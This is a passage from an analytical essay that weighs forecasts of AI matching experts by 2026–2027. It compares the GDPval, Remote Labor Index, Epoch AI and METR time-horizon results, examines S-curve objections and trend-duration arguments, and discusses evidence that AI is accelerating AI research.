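Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its answer, *w* the chance that the answer is good enough and *H* the time the professional would need alone. On the graded tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, but because *w* was only 39%, the whole process was 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If *w* were 84.9%, as it is for GPT-5.5, and the working and review times stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times as fast. Even if every answer were good enough, it would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still have to review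 the work.

### Tests that give different answers

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often judges rated the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, a month after Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval by what seems to be the same standard. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. OpenAI doesn't run this test, so such a large improvement on it makes it hard to dismiss GDPval's rise as the result of training for the test.

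Epoch AI's November test used tasks from its own work, and Hong graded the answers by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

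Doctors did much worse against AI in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a Microsoft study of simulated cases in which the diagnostician asks questions and orders tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

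Part of the disagreement comes from how completely the work is specified. GDPval supplies the brief and the files, while much of a research job is deciding what is worth doing. But missing information can't be the whole obstacle, because Microsoft's system also had to decide what to find out. Another difference is that a diagnosis has a correct answer, whereas nobody can look up whether a research report has picked the right findings.

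The tests also have different standards for passing. To pass a GDPval task, a model only has to do as well as one professional did on one occasion, and that work may have been mediocre. Epoch AI asked whether the model's work was good enough for Epoch AI's own purposes. By that standard, a model can come close on every task and still pass none, which is roughly what happened to Fable 5.2.

The result also depends on which humans the models are compared with. Generalists are a weak comparison for the journal's hardest cases, where a specialist would probably do better. In Epoch AI's comparison, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its staff, who know the organization well. METR found a similar gap between contractors and the people who maintained its software.

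### Whether AI matched the experts by the end of 2026

Schrittwieser based this forecast on GDPval, and by that measure it came true by 11 December 2025, more than a year before the deadline. This holds whether or not ties are counted in the model's favor.

"Many industries" is also accurate. GPT-5.5 was at parity in at least seven of the nine sectors. OpenAI gave no breakdown by sector, but the sectors have almost equal weight in the graded tasks, so a model that scored below 50% in three of them could not have averaged 84.9% even by winning every comparison in the other six. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 was at parity in at least 31 of the 44 occupations.

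The forecast has not quite been met for whole freelance projects. The best model had reached 41.3% in November, and there are less than four weeks left. The forecast is wrong if it is read as a claim that AI can do the experts' jobs. The most direct evidence is from Epoch AI, an organization that uses AI heavily and would have welcomed the help.

### The forecast for 2027

Evidence so far supports Schrittwieser's forecast that models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks" by the end of 2027. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60.0% of its GDPval comparisons outright in December 2025, two years early, although OpenAI did not publish how those wins were spread across occupations. Microsoft's system beat generalist physicians by a wide margin. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

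A more demanding version of the prediction would require AI to outperform experts at the work they are paid for. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points in 13 months, and nearly 13 months remain, so a model will probably pass 50% before the deadline. Whether a model will meet Epoch AI's standard is harder to predict. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% but did not meet the standard on any task. It fell short partly in having original ideas and recognizing which findings matter, which companies may find harder to train than formatting.

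## Can the trend be extended? Covid, S-curves and the record of forecasts

Schrittwieser's forecasts depend on METR's and OpenAI's trends holding for another year or two. He introduced them with a comparison to Covid, whose early growth many people missed because case numbers were still small. Kucharski, an epidemiologist, illustrates the mistake with a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after 46 minutes, but after 39 minutes it is less than 1% full, so a spectator judging by the water level would see no reason to leave.

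### What the Covid comparison supports

People make this mistake even when they know the growth rate. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants read the current number of US infections and learned that it was doubling every three days. Some then estimated the number 15 days ahead in a single guess, and others in steps of three days. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher. In another study, people guessed the case numbers for the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply playing down the epidemic.

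Someone who has read that time horizons double every seven months could easily make the same mistake. But the experiment tested whether people could work out what a growth rate implies, not whether the rate would last. The growth rate of Covid cases didn't last. The US had about 200,000 cases at the end of March, and if they had kept doubling every three days, they would have outnumbered the country's 330 million people by early May.

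Epidemiologists knew that Covid's growth had to slow because they understand what drives an epidemic. As Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) points out, they can forecast one from how fast the infection spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many can still catch it. Nobody has a similar model for AI, where growth depends on investment, computing power and what researchers discover. Better AI models may also speed up growth by helping to build their successors, whereas an epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect.

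The comparison therefore supports only Schrittwieser's diagnosis of a common error. Covid itself is an example of an exponential that bent.

### The S-curve objection

Many readers of the post pointed out that growth often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. They gave the example of airliners, which stopped getting faster in the 1970s. Some named limits that AI might soon reach. Companies had already trained their models on most of the useful text on the internet, for example, and the models could not keep learning after training as people do.

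Other readers replied that nobody expects growth to continue forever, and asked why it should slow down now. They argued that METR's trend had held for more than five years, and that models were so close to experts in many fields that one or two more years would take them past expert level.

That is a good reply to anyone who expects a plateau just because plateaus exist. It is weaker as a defence of the forecasts about experts, because it depends on models already having been close to experts at their actual work, which other readers disputed. The objection about data was more useful than the general one because it involved a specific cause and could be proved wrong. Progress has continued for more than a year since, partly because researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data. Alexander thinks nobody knows how long they can keep doing so.

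### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) turned the objection into statistics in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published that February. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models:

*h* = *γ* × σ(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

Here *h* is a model's horizon, *d* is its release date and σ is the S-shaped function METR uses for success rates. The ceiling is *γ*, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. The best models of that spring and summer had horizons of about two hours, which implies a ceiling of about four hours.

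The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the S-curve because METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. On their measure, a five-minute miss counts as much for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for GPT-5. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they used to fit it.

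METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because early data cannot fix a ceiling. Well before the inflection point, σ(*x*) is almost the same as e^*x*, so the formula becomes:

*h* ≈ *γ*e^(*δ*₂) × e^(*δ*₁*d*)

The ceiling now appears only in the product *γ*e^(*δ*₂), so a curve with twice the ceiling and a later inflection point fits the early data equally well. If horizons double every seven months, the inflection point moves seven months later.

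Ge and colleagues believed that the data already extended past the inflection point, so METR's algebra alone doesn't refute them, but results from newer models do. Their data ended with a model from 19 November 2025. A month later METR added Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes was above the curve's implied ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, exceeded that ceiling. Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the first model released after the analysis missed the predicted path.

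Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which splits capability into two parts:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

The base capability, *b*, comes from larger models and better data. The reasoning capability, *r*, comes from training models to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Horizons haven't leveled off either. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found them still doubling every 3.6 months.

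Part of the argument holds up despite these failures. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can grow roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore come from a series of techniques, each taking over as the gains from another run out. Alexander gives a similar account of the airspeed record, which three or four generations of engines raised to about 3,500 km/h before nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. On this view, extending AI's trend means betting that the next technique will arrive in time. The past seven years make that a reasonable bet, though we can't tell from them what the technique will be.

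Ge and colleagues concede that continued exponential growth is "a plausible viewpoint". The ICML 2026 version of their paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

### How long a trend should last

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but asks when. He argues that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has.

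Suppose an observer doesn't know what fraction of a trend is already over, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a seven-year-old trend ends within the next two years, it will have lasted less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven.

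METR's series covered about 6.6 years when Schrittwieser wrote. By this rule, the trend had a 10% chance of ending before mid-2026 and a 25% chance of ending before 2028. Those odds favor his forecasts, but he also said a sudden stop would be "extremely surprising", and a one-in-four chance is too high for that.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander gets 22% by counting from 2019. Progress sped up in 2024, however, and if a new trend began then, it was about two years old when he wrote in May 2026 and had an even chance of ending within two more years. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition, lowers the chance to one in eight. The rule also assumes that people examine a trend at a random moment, but they tend to notice trends that have already run for a long time. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the statistical distribution behind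 the 22% would mean for AI.

His rule is a default for people who know nothing about the causes, but forecasters have some knowledge of them. They can estimate how many data centers companies will build, and Alexander reports that those who model this think the current rate of scaling can continue for a few more years. He asks anyone who expects a slowdown to produce their own model or accept the default. That is fair, but people who extend the trend for decades should also produce a model.

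He also gives examples of forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. The UN repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Growth in airspeed, however, did level off. Anyone can list examples of either kind, so they show only that we can't tell from a curve's shape when it will bend.

### Exponential on which scale?

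Whether AI is improving exponentially depends on how one measures capability. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, though few people who used both models would agree. On a logarithmic scale, the same step was about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2. The data don't determine which scale measures capability itself.

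One reason to prefer the logarithmic scale is that the time a person needs tends to multiply as problems get harder. A mathematics student might need a few weeks for a problem that a professor solves in an hour, but few people would call the professor a hundred times better at mathematics. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady improvement in AI will produce exponential growth in time horizons.

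This doesn't affect the forecast of an eight-hour horizon, which is the same length of time on any scale. But the post's use of "exponential" may lead readers to picture an explosion of intelligence, when the chart is equally consistent with models getting better by the same amount every few months.

### Do straight lines beat experts?

Schrittwieser suggested that extending straight lines would probably predict the future better than most experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for AI solving a major open problem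 in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. The table gives his forecasts and others for the end of 2026, including one by Cotra. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are benchmarks of difficult mathematics and programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
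|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 24 hours (Cotra, January) | 27 hours in November 2026, on new tasks |

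The experts' errors don't by themselves show that extending a straight line would have worked better. Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours. If GPT-5's was about 27 minutes, METR's seven-month doubling time gives less than two and a half hours by the end of 2026, which is even lower than most experts' forecast. Only someone who extended the steeper trend since 2024 would have beaten them. Todd says he often forecast a value halfway between the two trends because he couldn't tell which would continue.

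The 50% horizon gives a similar result. Extended from GPT-5, the seven-month trend reaches about 10.6 hours by 20 November 2026, well short of the 27 hours METR reported that day. Cotra also started from the longer trend, updated to the end of 2025, and got a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours, which brought it closer to METR's figure.

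In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The January forecast now looks better than the March guess. The comparison is imperfect, because the 100-hour guess was about tasks like METR's older ones and the November tasks were harder. But it suggests that even a well-informed forecaster can read too much into one noisy measurement.

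Todd's comparison covers a single period in which progress sped up, so it favors forecasters who tend to expect rapid progress. The measures also aren't independent, since the same few models drive all of them. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who extended the benchmark trends and assumed similarly large economic effects would have done worse.

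Todd's results are also relevant to the complaint that Schrittwieser has an interest in his conclusion because he works at Anthropic. Company leaders have an even larger interest, yet Todd found them only a little too optimistic, with developments they expected in six months typically taking six to 18 months. People at these companies also see unreleased models, so they may know more than outsiders. Schrittwieser's interest is a good reason to check his choice of trends, but not to assume that he was wrong.

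### Why the trend got steeper

Simple extrapolation predicted slower progress than occurred, and one possible reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

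The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on unreleased models, because the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

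This also cannot explain the whole change. Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, and METR used the period from March 2024 as its baseline, so any speed-up at Anthropic came on top of that. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Training reasoning models, a source of growth that Ge and colleagues expected to run out, is a likelier cause of the 2024 acceleration.

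### From two years to ten

A forecast's accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence of its accuracy over a decade, because small differences in the growth rate compound. From a starting horizon of 27 hours, doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months give horizons that differ by a factor of three after one year and about 270 after five. By then, the horizon is roughly five working years at the slower rate and roughly 1,400 at the faster one. METR's data have supported both rates at different times.

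The causes of the trend are also less certain over longer periods. Companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use next year, but nobody has committed the money for 2035. Progress could also be much faster than the trend if AI keeps accelerating its own development. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

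Time horizons may also stop measuring difficulty. In the March post, Cotra argued that hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. Most large software projects are collections of smaller jobs that a team can divide. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them among copies of itself, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.
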